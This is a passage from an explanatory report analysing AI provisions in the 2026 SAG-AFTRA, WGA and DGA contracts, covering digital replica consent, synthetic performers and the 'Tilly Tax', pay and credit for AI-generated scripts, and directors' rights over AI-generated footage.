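The summary mentions no fee for dubbing. An actor can ask for a fee in return for her consent, but a studio will probably seek it in her employment contract, as it may for other uses in the same film. Most actors may then have to choose between accepting the dubbing and losing the job.

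Even so, this is one of the bigger gains of 2026, because studios must now ask before doing something they were previously explicitly allowed to do. The law firm Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries* lists it among the new protections in an article about Equity, the British performers' union. Equity responded to the American deal by saying it would accept nothing below the "global industry standard" on AI.

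### Refusing a scan

A producer can refuse to hire an actor who does not agree to be scanned, as the union concedes in its 2024 bulletin. The union says producers could always choose whom to hire and had already made scans a condition of work, but were "less open about it". Actors now get notice and can decide whether they want the job.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, made a similar argument in KCRW's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA’s contract’s AI language*. He compared a job that requires a replica to one that requires a temporary move abroad, which an actor is free to turn down. He added that if a producer asks for a replica after hiring an actor, the actor can refuse and must still be paid for the project.

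This protects actors well against surprise scans on set, but less well when an actor needs the work and learns of the scan when she gets the offer. The comparison with a move abroad is also imperfect, because she can come home when the job ends, but the studio keeps the scan. Her main protection is that the studio normally cannot make her agree in advance to its use in unrelated films. The pressure to consent when she is hired therefore mostly concerns one production or a set of named ones, rather than the permanent use of her likeness that actors feared in 2023.

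Since 2026 a producer must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan a performer or background actor. Before, it could scan everyone in a cast simply to have the data. The new requirement should discourage that, but it is not hard to meet, because the producer needs only a reason it can state. A reason such as "we may need to fix shots after filming" might be enough.

The producer does not have to volunteer its reason for a scan when it hires an actor. According to the summary, disclosure is not "automatically" required, which suggests, but does not establish, that the producer may have to answer if asked. The 2023 rules require a description of the intended use when the producer seeks consent to use a replica, but not when it seeks consent to make one. An actor could therefore have to decide whether to be scanned without knowing why the producer wants the scan or how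 it will be used. She can later refuse any use that requires her consent, but the producer will already have the scan.

The union can file a grievance over a scan and seek the information it needs to pursue it. This will help most when a producer scans many people and cannot explain why. An actor with a job offer has less reason to start a dispute, especially if she hopes to work for the producer again.

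### Biometric data and minors

Producers may no longer use performers' fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film or program. They may still use them for security, such as opening a door on set. The summary's list does not include facial measurements or voice recordings, which are more useful for making a replica, but the rules on replicas cover many uses of them.

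Another new clause forbids producers from using a minor's replica to show the child nude or in simulated sexual activity. The ban also covers background actors. As summarized, it has no exception for consent, so a parent could not authorize such a use.

### Storing a replica and selling it

In 2024 SAG-AFTRA acknowledged that its contract with the studios had no rules on storing replicas, unlike its agreement with the AI voice company Replica Studios. It pointed members to state privacy laws instead. Producers must now allow only people with a legitimate business need to access replicas, and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorized access, use or copying.

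The limit on access is fairly clear. The promise about security is weaker because it only requires precautions that are reasonable for a business of the producer's kind. A producer that took them may not have broken the contract even if thieves copy an actor's replica. A small production company might argue that it could not afford the systems a major studio uses. The summary includes no duty to encrypt replicas, delete them after a film is finished, or tell actors about a theft. A duty to delete unused scans would have been valuable because an actor cannot change her face after a scan is stolen.

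Another worry was that a studio might sell a replica or go out of business. In 2024 the union told members that a buyer would still need their consent, since "the assets cannot be separated from the obligations that attach to them". But it warned in its answers to members' questions that bankruptcy law is complex and might create exceptions. A buyer that had never signed the union's contract might also deny that it had to follow the rules or go to arbitration.

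Under the 2026 contract, a producer that transfers a replica remains responsible for compliance unless the union approves the buyer's financial responsibility and the buyer promises in writing to follow the replica rules and accept arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and cannot withhold approval unreasonably. This rule gives studios a good reason to sell only to buyers that accept the terms. It will protect actors less if the seller is bankrupt, since the seller's continuing responsibility may then be worth very little.

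### Replicas during a strike

A studio that could keep filming with replicas would have less reason to settle a strike. In 2024 the union told members that they could withhold consent to the use of their replicas during a strike. But it acknowledged that a studio could still use a replica in a way the actor had specifically agreed to before the strike began. The union said this would not weaken a strike, but a studio with enough earlier consents might have been able to complete important scenes.

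The new contract bars producers from using a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. The summary does not address consent given before the strike. The ban seems to cover any use that requires consent, even if the studio has already obtained it, since a ban only on uses without consent would have added little to the 2023 rules.

Studios could still do work that requires no consent, such as cleaning up sound or finishing scenes substantially as actors performed them. Studios might also be able to use replicas when only another union is on strike. If the writers strike in May 2030, for example, the actors will still be under contract, so they probably would not meet the condition of being able to refuse work.

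## When may a studio use a performer made entirely by AI?

The contract allows a studio to put a Synthetic in a human role, but the studio must first notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain with it. The studio must also show that the Synthetic brings the film "significant additional value" that neither a live actor nor a digital replica could bring. If the union thinks a studio has broken the rules, it can ask an arbitrator for damages, which may exceed what an actor would have earned.

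As with the rules on replicas, the 2026 wording comes mostly from the Association of Talent Agents' excerpt of the union's summary.

### What counts as a Synthetic

A figure must meet all five conditions in the definition to count as a Synthetic. Other parts of the actors' contract may still cover a figure that does not.

| Condition | A figure that fails it | What the producer owes instead |
|---|---|---|
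| Generative AI creates the figure | A pedestrian whom effects artists model by hand | Nothing under the rules on Synthetics |
| The producer has hired no human for the role | An invented face on an actor who plays the scene in a motion-capture suit | The actor's usual pay |
| The producer intends the figure to pass for a human performer, and it does | A talking dragon | Nothing, unless an actor plays or voices it |
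| Nobody can recognize it as a particular performer | A waiter with a well-known actor's face | Usually consent and pay, under the rules on replicas |
| No human voices it | A newsreader whose lines an actor records | Pay for the voice work |

The voice condition may be the easiest to exploit. A producer could hire an actor to record a character's lines in one day and have software generate the face and body for the whole film. The character would then fall outside the rules on Synthetics, and the producer would not have to show that the generated figure added any value. The actor would get one day's work on a role that might otherwise have taken several weeks on set.

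A figure must also look human for the rules to apply. A producer that generates an obviously artificial shopkeeper may therefore escape the rules even if the shopkeeper replaced an actor. The producer could even argue that the rules don't cover a famous AI-generated figure, because the audience knows it is artificial. The union could answer that the condition concerns how the figure looks on screen. That seems the better reading, since otherwise a studio could avoid the rules just by announcing that it had used AI.

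Another reason the rules don't cover creatures is that they aren't human. Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract* (2023) notes that the original rules did not apply to non-human characters, and the 2026 value test covers only a "human role" that a human would otherwise play. An android that looks exactly like a person is a harder case. A producer could say the role is not human, and the union could reply that human actors have played androids for decades.

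It is also unclear whether the clause on Synthetics covers a generated crowd. Most of the new clauses on replicas mention background actors as well as performers, but this clause refers only to a "natural performer".

Suppose a producer asks an AI system for a new character with a certain actress's eyes. Under a 2023 rule, the producer needs her consent if the prompt includes her name and features and people can recognize the eyes as hers. SAG-AFTRA lists the eyes, ears, nose and mouth as the features that count. According to Loeb & Loeb, the producer must also bargain. The rule does not cover an actress whose films were in the system's training data but whose features nobody can recognize in the result.

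### Tilly Norwood and the "Tilly Tax"

SAG-AFTRA's members already disagreed about synthetic performers in 2023. Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023) reported a conflict over consent and pay for these performers, which resemble no particular actor but come from AI models trained on real actors. Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised the union on AI during the talks, opposed the deal. In an interview quoted in Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations*, she said synthetic performers would take jobs from actors without paying union dues or contributing to the pension and health plans.

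Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", became a concrete example of this worry in 2025. SAG-AFTRA already had the right to bargain over payment for the use of such figures, but a producer could bargain in good faith, agree to pay nothing and still use one.

SAG-AFTRA's main demand going into the 2026 talks was that producers pay as much for a synthetic performance as for a human one, according to The Week's *Actors union and studios seal deal amid growing AI concerns* (2026). Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said he would not accept a deal unless the studios conceded more on AI.

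People in the industry called the expected proposal the "Tilly Tax". According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, a production that used a synthetic performer would have paid into a compensation fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. For a role that takes a week to film, that would be at least $4,456 at the minimum rate in force since July 2026. The producer could still have saved on costs other than the basic wage.

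The tax would have answered part of Bateman's objection, because the union's members would have received some money when a studio used a Synthetic in place of an actor. But the actor would still have lost the job, and without other limits, a studio could have used as many Synthetics as it was willing to pay for.

Two studio sources told TheWrap that the companies would not consider the tax because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios have long been reluctant to agree to contract terms for a technology before they have a record of using it, and this reluctance contributed to the 2023 impasse over AI.

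This is not a very convincing reason to refuse, because a fee on something a studio never does costs it nothing. The studios more likely wanted to avoid setting a fee before they knew how useful Synthetics would be, since a fee is hard to lower once a union has won it. That is an understandable position for an employer, but it suggests that they were keeping open the option of using Synthetics.

### What advertisers agreed to pay

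SAG-AFTRA had already won a fixed price for some synthetic performers in advertising. It negotiates commercials contracts with the Joint Policy Committee, which represents advertisers and their agencies. According to DLA Piper (2025), whose lawyers worked on the deal for the committee, the union's board unanimously approved the new contract on April 27, 2025. The two sides reached the deal without a strike. *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues, 2025) describes this as rare in recent entertainment bargaining because disputes over AI had often stalled talks.

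When a commercial combines a synthetic performer with at least one human in a principal on-camera role, the producer must pay one and a half session fees for the synthetic performer, according to *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract*, a guide for producers and advertisers. A session fee is what a performer earns for a recording session. The producer must also pay the minimum for showing the commercial, if one is due. Payment is due within thirty days of the first airing.

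If the session fee for a human is $1,000, for example, a synthetic performer costs $1,500. An advertiser therefore can't save on session fees by replacing an actor who works for the minimum, although it might save a lot by replacing a star. If everyone in a commercial is synthetic, there is no fixed price, and the producer negotiates directly with the union.

An advertiser can therefore work out the cost of a synthetic performer in advance and decide whether it is worth it, while a film producer has no set price to pay and must justify its choice instead. Crabtree-Ireland expects the film rules to discourage the use of synthetic performers about as well as the fee does in commercials. But the advertisers' deal weakens the studios' claim that it was too early to agree on a price, because by 2026 they had one to copy or adapt.

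### From notice to damages: the case of a dangerous stunt

Suppose a studio is making an adventure film in which a bridge inspector talks briefly with the hero, then falls to her death when the bridge collapses. An actress would need about a week to film the part. The producer wants to generate the inspector entirely with AI, including her voice and a face that isn't any real person's, without hiring anyone for the role. The inspector is a Synthetic in a human role, so the 2026 procedure applies.

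The companies have agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and have promised that humans will continue to do the work the contract covers. TheWrap reports that they agreed to use union actors "overwhelmingly". None of these commitments sets a quota, and one AI-generated inspector in a film with sixty human actors would probably not violate the principle. The principle is more likely to help the union when the argument over value is close, because an arbitrator could rely on it to rule for a human.

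**Notice.** The producer must tell the union that it wants to use a Synthetic. The union's summary mentions a "strict notice and bargaining schedule" but does not give the number of days for either stage. In an interview with TheWrap, Crabtree-Ireland estimated that the whole process would take about a month, possibly including arbitration. That is fast for a dispute that goes to an arbitrator, so the estimate probably assumes tight deadlines. Based on this estimate, to film the bridge scene on October 1, the producer should notify the union by the start of September.

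**Bargaining.** The union and the producer then negotiate. In 2023 they negotiated over payment, and the producer did not have to justify using a synthetic performer. Now it must also show what the Synthetic adds. Neither side has to settle, but they might agree that an actress will voice the inspector, or that the producer will pay the union's benefit plans what an actress would have earned. That payment would amount to a Tilly Tax on a single role.

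**Value compared with a human.** The producer's best argument is safety, since no stunt performer can safely fall with a collapsing bridge. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that producers usually justify synthetic performers by pointing to something too dangerous or physically impossible for a human. The union might dispute how much of the fall is too dangerous, but it would probably have to concede that some of it is.

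**Value compared with a replica.** Danger is a much weaker argument for choosing a Synthetic over a replica, because a replica cannot get hurt either. The producer could hire an actress for the conversation and use her replica for the fall. Crabtree-Ireland sees Synthetics and replicas as similar, with "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". If he is right, the producer will struggle to name anything a Synthetic inspector can do on the bridge that a replica can't. This comparison is the strongest part of the new rules because it removes the most obvious excuse for using a Synthetic.

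Crabtree-Ireland prefers replicas because a real performer must consent and receive payment. This reason applies less to dangerous stunts, which are an exception to the consent and pay rules for replicas, so the actress might earn money only for the days she films the conversation. But she would still have a job, which she would not if the producer generated the whole character.

Stunt workers could lose work either way, because the value test protects the inspector's role for an actress but not the work of staging her fall. If the producer creates the entire fall digitally, it needs no stunt double and perhaps no stunt coordinator for the scene. On most television programs, a coordinator on a flat deal earns at least $1,696 a day in the contract's first year, according to AMPTP's wage tables.

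If the talks fail and the producer generates the inspector anyway, the union can take the case to an arbitrator and argue that the Synthetic did not bring significant additional value. The union does not seem to have a veto. In 2023, according to Loeb & Loeb, an arbitrator could award only money in these disputes, and the 2026 summary also mentions only damages, so the arbitrator probably could not order the studio to cut the inspector from the film.

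**Damages.** An actress hired for the week at the minimum would have earned $4,456. The producer would also have owed 22% of that, or $980, to the pension and health plans, for a total of $5,436 before residuals. If damages were capped at this amount, a producer would have little to lose financially by breaking the rule. It would pay nothing if the union never challenged it, and about what it would have paid an actress if it lost in arbitration.

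Under the 2026 agreement, damages will "not necessarily be limited" to a performer's pay. The union can therefore ask for more, but the summary gives no formula for the amount. Arbitrators usually compensate for losses instead of punishing employers, so the union would need to show further harm, such as work that other members lost. Even an award of about $27,000, five times the cost of the actress, would be small for a major studio film. The threat of damages is more serious when a Synthetic takes a leading role, because the arbitrator would start from a much larger salary.

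### Is "do not intend" a promise?

The union's own wording is softer than the firm prohibition some news reports describe. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* says the contract allows AI performers "only if" they bring significant additional value. But the union's wording, as quoted in Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026), is that producers "do not intend" to use a Synthetic in a human role unless it meets that test. A producer might therefore argue that it had no plan to use Synthetics when the contract took effect but developed one in 2028.

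The damages clause weakens that argument. It allows the union to go to arbitration if a producer violates "any of the foregoing", which includes the statement about intentions. The most obvious violation would be using a Synthetic that fails the test. The summary also says producers "must demonstrate" the additional value compared with a replica, which suggests a duty. An arbitrator who read the clauses together would probably treat the statement as binding. Still, the union would not face this argument if the statement said "producers will not", and the studios presumably had a reason for preferring the weaker phrase.

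According to TheWrap, no union could negotiate an outright ban, given how much studios are already experimenting with AI. That is probably true of a ban on every use, but it doesn't explain why the companies could not have made a firm promise with the same exception for significant additional value.

### Could saving money count as value?

Insiders told TheWrap that the parties did not agree on a definition of "significant additional value". Studios would want some Synthetics mainly because they are cheap, so an arbitrator may have to decide whether a lower cost counts as value.

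The available wording favors the union. The value must go to "the motion picture", not to the producer, and the comparison is with "what can be done" with a replica. Both phrases suggest that the test concerns what appears on screen. A producer could reply that it would spend the savings on a more spectacular bridge collapse, which audiences would see, but it could say something similar about almost any Synthetic that costs less than an actor. If arbitrators accepted that argument, the test would exclude very little, which the parties are unlikely to have wanted.

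The union may find creative arguments harder to answer. A director might want a face that nobody associates with an earlier role, though an unknown actor could usually provide one. A studio might want a character who stays the same age through ten sequels. A digital replica of an actor could do that too, but the studio would need the actor's consent for later films. Not needing consent benefits the studio, but it is hard to see how it improves the film.

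A studio may have the best case for using a Synthetic when the character is also synthetic. Crabtree-Ireland gave the example of a producer who wants to portray such a character with synthetic output. A film about an AI-generated celebrity could plausibly gain something from casting a real AI-generated figure. Even then, the union could argue that an actor or her replica would be just as convincing.

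Ivy Kagen Bierman, who chairs the entertainment practice at the law firm Loeb & Loeb, sees an advantage in leaving the standard open. She told TheWrap that the unions and studios can discuss real projects as the technology changes and use what they learn to write more concrete terms in the next contract. A definition written in 2026 might not suit the technology of 2029. But an open standard gives the first arbitrators a lot of influence. If an early case involves an unusually good reason for using a Synthetic, the studios may win a broad ruling that they can cite in weaker cases.

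### Will delay and legal risk deter studios?

The union expects few producers to try this. A producer would have to allow about a month for the process while booking sound stages, locations and actors, and could still lose in arbitration. Union leaders think the rules will confine Synthetics to a small number of edge cases, according to RedShark News (2026). Crabtree-Ireland told members who felt uncertain about AI that the companies were uncertain too, and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent."

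This is persuasive for small roles. Few producers would bargain for a month and pay lawyers' fees to save $5,436 on the role of a bridge inspector. Hiring an actor would usually be quicker, which matters particularly in television, where writers may add a minor character only days before filming.

The deterrent is weaker for a role that would cost millions to cast, or for a plan to use the same Synthetic throughout a franchise. The possible savings are then large enough to justify the legal fees, and a studio that has spent years developing a film can plan for a month's delay. The possible damages are also larger, but the studio might treat them as another project cost.

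Delay also matters less if the producer generates the figure after filming, because this doesn't require a sound stage or a place in the shooting schedule. A producer that decides during editing to add a generated witness to a courtroom scene may have months before the film's release, enough time to finish the process without delaying it.

Uncertainty may not last either. At first, a studio risks becoming the test case and facing a hostile union and bad publicity. Once arbitrators have decided a few disputes, companies will know better what they can get away with. Synthetics would stay rare if the rulings clearly favored the union, but clear wins for the studios could remove most of the deterrent well before the contract expires in 2030.

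A Tilly Tax would have been more predictable. It would have protected the minimum wage for each role without requiring anyone to decide what "value" means, but a studio could always have paid it and used the Synthetic. The actual rules could prevent some uses, cost a studio more than hiring an actor, or cost it nothing. The union accepted less certainty for a chance at a better result, though it may have had no choice because the studios firmly refused the tax.

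### Since July 2026

There appear to be no public reports of a notice, dispute or arbitration over a Synthetic between July 1, when the contract took effect, and early December 2026. The rules may be deterring studios, or studios may simply have had no use for Synthetics in those five months. Some cases may also have gone unreported, because producers send notices to the union, not the press, and the two sides can settle disagreements privately.

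The new rules are influencing other SAG-AFTRA contracts. Lang (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* that the television animation agreement adopts AI improvements from the live-action deal and keeps provisions written for animation performers. The separate provisions matter because a cartoon character does not pass for a human on screen, so the definition of a Synthetic would not cover most animated roles, even if AI generated the voice.

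Netflix has signed the main film and television contract but also has its own agreement with SAG-AFTRA. The two sides reached a tentative deal on a new version of that agreement in November 2026 (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract*). They planned to publish the details after the union's national board voted, so it was not yet clear whether Netflix had accepted the same terms on Synthetics as in the main contract.

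## What may a studio do with AI-written material?

A studio may use AI to generate ideas, outlines or whole scripts. If it asks a writer to base a script on this material, it must disclose that AI produced it, and must pay and credit the writer as if the material did not exist. These rules have been in Article 72 of the writers' contract since 2023. The 2026 agreement changes only the last of the article's seven paragraphs.

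### Why AI output is not "literary material"

AI output is not literary material because AI is not a person and so cannot be a "writer", as the companies agreed in their 2023 memorandum with the WGA. This also applies to earlier contracts, so a studio cannot claim that an AI text from 2022 is a script.

The WGA's opening proposal in 2023 would have banned AI from writing or rewriting literary material and from serving as source material, according to a WGA list of demands and responses. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about "advancements in technology". In the final deal, the guild won most of what it wanted on source material but did not get a ban on AI writing.

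A writer explaining the deal to LAist in 2023 said that AI output "does not stand on its own", so a studio cannot treat it like a book it wants to adapt.

### What a "rewrite" of an AI draft costs

Suppose a studio uses AI to generate a screenplay for a film that will cost at least $5 million, then asks a writer to rewrite it. If a person had written the draft, the minimum for the rewrite would be $46,152. Because AI generated the draft, the studio owes the minimum for a full screenplay, $103,822, plus $23,077 for a writer who starts with no assigned material, according to AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026). The total, $126,899, is also the minimum for an original screenplay in the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026).

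The same principle applies to outlines and television. The table gives minimums for the contract's first year, through May 1, 2027. The first and last rows are like examples in the contract, and the other two follow from the same rule.

| The studio provides | The writer must produce | Minimum if a person wrote the material | Minimum if AI generated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A screenplay for a film costing $5 million or more | A rewrite | $46,152 | $126,899 |
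| A screenplay for a cheaper film | A rewrite | $30,273 | $61,990 |
| An outline for a film costing $5 million or more | A screenplay | $103,822 | $126,899 |
| A story for a one-hour network prime-time episode | A script | $31,225 | $47,460 |

The studio might also have to hire the writer for a rewrite. If it hires someone to write a first draft for no more than 225% of the minimum (200% before 2026), it must also hire that person for a rewrite, for at least $46,152. Article 72 does not mention this rule, but the guild could reasonably argue that a writer who gets paid for a first draft should get the rewrite too.

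If the studio later hires a second writer to revise the first writer's script, it can pay the ordinary rewrite minimum, because that script is literary material. The two jobs would cost at least $173,051 in total. If the AI draft had counted as a script, two rewrites would have cost $92,304.

### Credit and separated rights

An AI draft has no claim to credit and cannot count as source material when the guild and the studio determine credit. The person who rewrites it is the first writer, and the studio must count that person's script when it determines a later writer's credit. The law firm Perkins Coie concludes that this person "will be credited as the first writer". That is slightly too strong, because later writers may change the script so much that the first one loses credit.

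A film's credited writers share 1.2% of the distributor's receipts from television and streaming, or $120,000 on receipts of $10 million. A writer who loses credit also loses a share of that money.

Previously, a television writer who adapted existing material usually got a "Teleplay by" credit and only about two-thirds of the full residual. For a one-hour episode on one of the largest streaming services, the difference would be about $10,300 in the first year, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. Under another 2026 change, this writer gets the full residual if nobody else has a "Story by" credit. AI can't receive that credit, so television writers now have a second protection against losing part of their residuals to an AI-generated story.

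A writer also cannot lose "separated rights" because of an AI draft. The author of original material can keep these rights, which include payment for some sequels, after selling a script. Without this rule, a studio could generate a short premise with AI and argue that the writer's script was not original.

### Where the pay rule is weaker

Article 72 protects minimum pay better than it protects higher fees. Suppose a writer usually charges $500,000 for an original script and $200,000 for a rewrite. A studio with an AI draft might offer her $200,000, which is above the $126,899 minimum. The guild could argue that the AI draft must not affect her "compensation" at all, but the contract's examples cover only minimums. In practice, she would have to negotiate the higher fee herself.

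The article also doesn't clearly cover AI revisions between human drafts. Suppose one writer completes a script, the studio has AI revise it, and a second writer then rewrites the result. The studio could argue that the second writer is working from a human script and is owed only $46,152. It would have used AI for a rewrite it might otherwise have paid a person to do. The guild's original proposal would have forbidden this. The guaranteed second job gives some first writers a chance to do at least one revision themselves.

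The special rules on disclosure, pay and credit also don't apply to AI material that a company has already published or used commercially, such as an AI-written novel that a studio releases and then hires someone to adapt. The companies promised not to publish AI material for the purpose of evading these rules, but the guild would have to prove that purpose. Proving it could be difficult if the novel had sold well, but easy if the studio had put it on an obscure website a week before hiring the writer.

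Staff writers on a television series earn the same weekly salary whether or not they start from an AI outline, but they could lose income if the outline allowed the studio to hire them for fewer weeks.

### Could a studio film an AI script without a writer?

Article 72 does not require a studio to hire a writer for a film. A studio could generate a script and shoot it unchanged without hiring a writer, and it would owe no fee under the article. It could also generate a hundred film ideas and hire a writer for only the best one.

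American copyright law protects only human authorship, so a studio might be unable to stop a competitor from copying the text of a purely AI-written script. That risk would shrink if a writer revised the script enough to make a substantial contribution, but the studio would then owe the writer the full fee.

Staffing rules that aren't about AI also protect television writers. Companies must employ two writers besides the showrunner while some programs are in production. From January 2027, this requirement will cover more pay-television and expensive streaming series. AI can't fill either position because it is not a "writer" under the contract. For these series, the staffing rules probably protect jobs more directly than Article 72 does.

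### What a studio must disclose

The duty to disclose applies when a company gives a writer AI-produced text and instructs the writer to use it as the basis for a script. Article 72 does not require the disclosure to be in writing and sets no deadline for it, so a writer could learn about the AI draft only after accepting the job. The article also gives writers no right to refuse to work from AI drafts, although they can turn down the job if they learn of the draft in time.

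The WGA's guidance to members describes a broader disclosure duty than the contract's wording does. *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to members' rights, lists AI-generated notes among the materials employers must disclose. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a WGA web page for members, also includes materials that merely incorporate AI text. Disclosing these would be good practice, but a studio could argue that, under the contract, notes on a writer's own draft are not the "basis" for the script, or that an executive gave the writer an AI outline only as inspiration.

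The broader description also leaves out scripts by writers who used AI with permission. Under the contract, their work is literary material, not something AI "produced". So a studio that gives such a script to another writer doesn't seem to have to disclose the AI use, even if AI generated several scenes.

Undisclosed AI use is hard to detect. An executive could generate a two-page outline, change a few sentences and present it as her own. A writer given the outline might suspect AI but have no way to prove it. A full screenplay is harder to hide, because the studio must notify the guild and all participating writers of the proposed credits, and someone would notice that the first draft had no author. The rules will therefore probably work better for scripts than for short outlines and notes.

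### When a writer wants to use AI

A writer must get the company's consent before using generative AI and must follow its policies. The company can refuse, for example because AI text might weaken its copyright. Its policies also apply when it buys a finished script from a professional writer.

The consent rule has no exception for research or brainstorming. Read literally, it would require a writer to get permission before asking a chatbot how a 1920s telephone exchange worked. Few companies are likely to object, but policies differ, and the guild advises writers to check with their employer. It also warns that some AI services may train on what users upload, so pasting a confidential script into a chatbot could expose the company's material as well as break its rules.

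If the company consents to a writer using AI, the writer keeps full pay and credit for the script, including any AI text in it. The contract doesn't specify what happens if a writer uses AI secretly. The writer would be breaking the rules, and the company might argue that the AI passages are not literary material and that it owes the writer nothing for them.

A company may not require a writer, as a condition of employment, to use AI that generates script material. It may require other AI tools, such as software that checks for plagiarism. The ban covers only programs that produce writing, so it seems a company may also require a writer to use an image generator, for instance to illustrate a pitch.

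The ban on requiring AI does little about indirect pressure. A studio could set a deadline that is hard to meet without AI, or prefer writers who say they like using it. The guild could argue that such a preference is a condition of employment, but a writer who doesn't get a job rarely learns why. An explicit demand that a hired writer use ChatGPT is much easier to challenge. The guild asks members to report any request to use AI, and WGA West has an AI Advisory Committee that collects their experiences.

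The guild also tells writers to refuse AI transcription when they pitch an idea, including on Zoom. A transcript would give the studio a written version of the pitch that it hadn't paid for. Article 72 doesn't mention transcription, so the guild's advice is based on its longstanding objection to unpaid writing.

### The meetings, and what changed in 2026

The guild can request meetings twice a year on how each company uses, and intends to use, generative AI in script development and production. These meetings are much better than the studios' first offer in 2023 because the guild can ask a particular company about its own plans instead of hearing about technology in general.

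The meetings could help the guild notice patterns an individual writer would miss. For example, if several writers report suspiciously similar outlines from one studio, the guild can ask that studio whether it generates outlines with AI. But the studio doesn't have to change its plans, and the contract doesn't list documents it must bring. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent the guild from warning members about what it learns.

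The rule on meetings is in Paragraph G, the only part of Article 72 that the WGA and the companies rewrote in 2026.

| Subject of Paragraph G | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings on AI use | At least twice a year at the guild's request, under confidentiality agreements | Unchanged |
| Licenses to train AI | Not covered | Written notice to the guild, and a discussion if it asks |
| The guild's rights under federal labor law | Agreeing to the meetings does not waive them | Nothing in Paragraph G waives them |
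| The companies' rights under federal labor law | Not mentioned | Nothing in Paragraph G waives them |

The broader protection of the guild's labor-law rights matters because a company might otherwise have argued that the guild had accepted the new notice of training licenses in place of its legal right to seek further information. The last row gives companies no new rights, but it may help them argue that they never agreed to bargain further during the contract or to hand over confidential business information.

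### What writers sought in 2026, and how they judged the result

The guild published a list of demands in March 2026 that included expanded AI protections, and 97% of members supported the list, according to ArcaMax. The guild dropped its best-known AI demand, payment for training, according to Quartz (2026).

The guild seems to have been fairly satisfied with the rules on AI-written scripts, which would explain why its negotiators left most of Article 72 alone. Before the talks, they said that the 2023 protections had "held up" and that studios were not trying to replace writers with AI, according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. They were well placed to judge, since they hear from members and can question studios, but they would have had trouble detecting the undisclosed uses that Article 72 handles worst.

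Critics found the additions small. Quartz called AI "an afterthought" in the deal, and The A.V. Club said the new notice made licensing scripts only "slightly more onerous" for studios. Some writers may have cared more about avoiding another strike. According to an NPR report on OPB, some writers, performers and producers welcomed the tentative agreement with relief. The ratification vote covered the whole contract, so it is weak evidence of what members thought of the AI rules.

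The critics are right that the 2026 deal added little on AI-written scripts. A duty to disclose AI-generated notes and outlines in writing would have been more useful, as would a clear rule on AI revisions between human drafts. Neither would have required the studios to share licensing revenue, which they had refused to do.

No dispute over an AI draft under Article 72 seems to have become public by early December 2026. The guild's AI page, updated November 13, lists court briefs and support for legislation but no grievance or arbitration against a studio. That is consistent with the negotiators' view that studios were following the rules, but writers also can't file a complaint if they don't know AI wrote the draft they were given.

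## Who controls footage made by AI?

Under the 2026 DGA agreement, the director of a film or television episode also directs the footage that generative AI produces for it. The studio must disclose its plans to use AI while negotiating her employment and consult her before using AI in the creative parts of the work. But whoever holds final cut still decides which shots appear in the finished version.

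The 2026 wording quoted here comes from short guides the DGA wrote for television directors in July 2026, not from the signed memorandum, which may contain conditions the guides leave out. The older rules come from the 2023 contract itself.

### What "creative rights" are

A director's creative rights let her take part in artistic decisions about a film that somebody else pays for and owns. Article 7 of the DGA's *Basic Agreement of 2023* (2023) sets out these rights. Only the director assigned to a film may direct it, and the company may not make any creative decision about it without consulting her. The company must consider her advice in good faith but does not have to follow it.

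Some of the director's rights are stronger. After filming, she supervises the first full edit, called the director's cut. She gets four days for most one-hour television episodes and at least ten weeks for most theatrical films. During that time, nobody may interfere or edit the footage without her, "including editing by electronic means". A producer who had software assemble a rival version during this period would therefore break the contract. The company also needs her consent to add a stunt to the shooting script or make one more difficult, though she can't withhold it unreasonably.

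Final cut is the power to decide on the released version. The director's deal memo, the short document that records her terms, names the person who holds it. A few famous film directors negotiate it for themselves, but directors of television episodes rarely have it.

### Footage without a shoot

Many of these rights are written for footage that comes from a shoot. The director sees each day's footage. Before filming starts, the company must tell her what a second unit (a separate crew under another director) will film. If she completes the scheduled filming, she may direct any added scenes "to be photographed".

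An editor or effects artist could use AI to generate a street, a crowd or a whole scene weeks after filming ends, and may take instructions from a producer rather than the director. A director who wasn't consulted might not see the result until the episode came out. Before 2026, a studio could also have argued that the director had no right to direct the new scene because it involved no photography.

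Visual effects raised a similar problem long ago, and the contract requires the company to involve the director in discussions about trick shots, miniatures, backgrounds and stock film. This rule works well enough when effects artists fill in part of a shot the director has planned, but less well when software can produce the entire scene.

### The 2023 sideletter

The sideletter renewed in 2026 reserves DGA members' duties for people. The DGA's guide to the 2023 rules, *Summary Television*, applies this to directors, so a studio can't name software as the director of an episode.

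The sideletter's other main rule, on consulting guild members before using AI creatively, drew criticism in 2023. Axios called the deal "purposely vague" and reported that striking writers thought it gave directors no meaningful protection.

The guild's own critics, whom Reynolds cites, were right that a studio could still overrule a director after consulting her. Article 7 already required companies to consult directors on every creative decision, so the rule mainly served to stop studios from treating AI as a purely technical matter. The sideletter gave directors no veto over AI, although the contract gives them a qualified one over added stunts.

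### "Footage is footage"

In 2026 the companies agreed that using generative AI, or any other technology, does not weaken a director's existing creative rights. The guild's guide to production, *Episodic Director Creative Rights*, sums this up as "footage is footage". It tells directors that they act as the director whether the footage comes from a camera, a computer or some other technology.

An older clause in the same contract protects the director's cut against changes in editing technology, "whether now known or not". It mentions CMX, an early computerized editing system. The 2026 rule extends this principle from editing images to making them.

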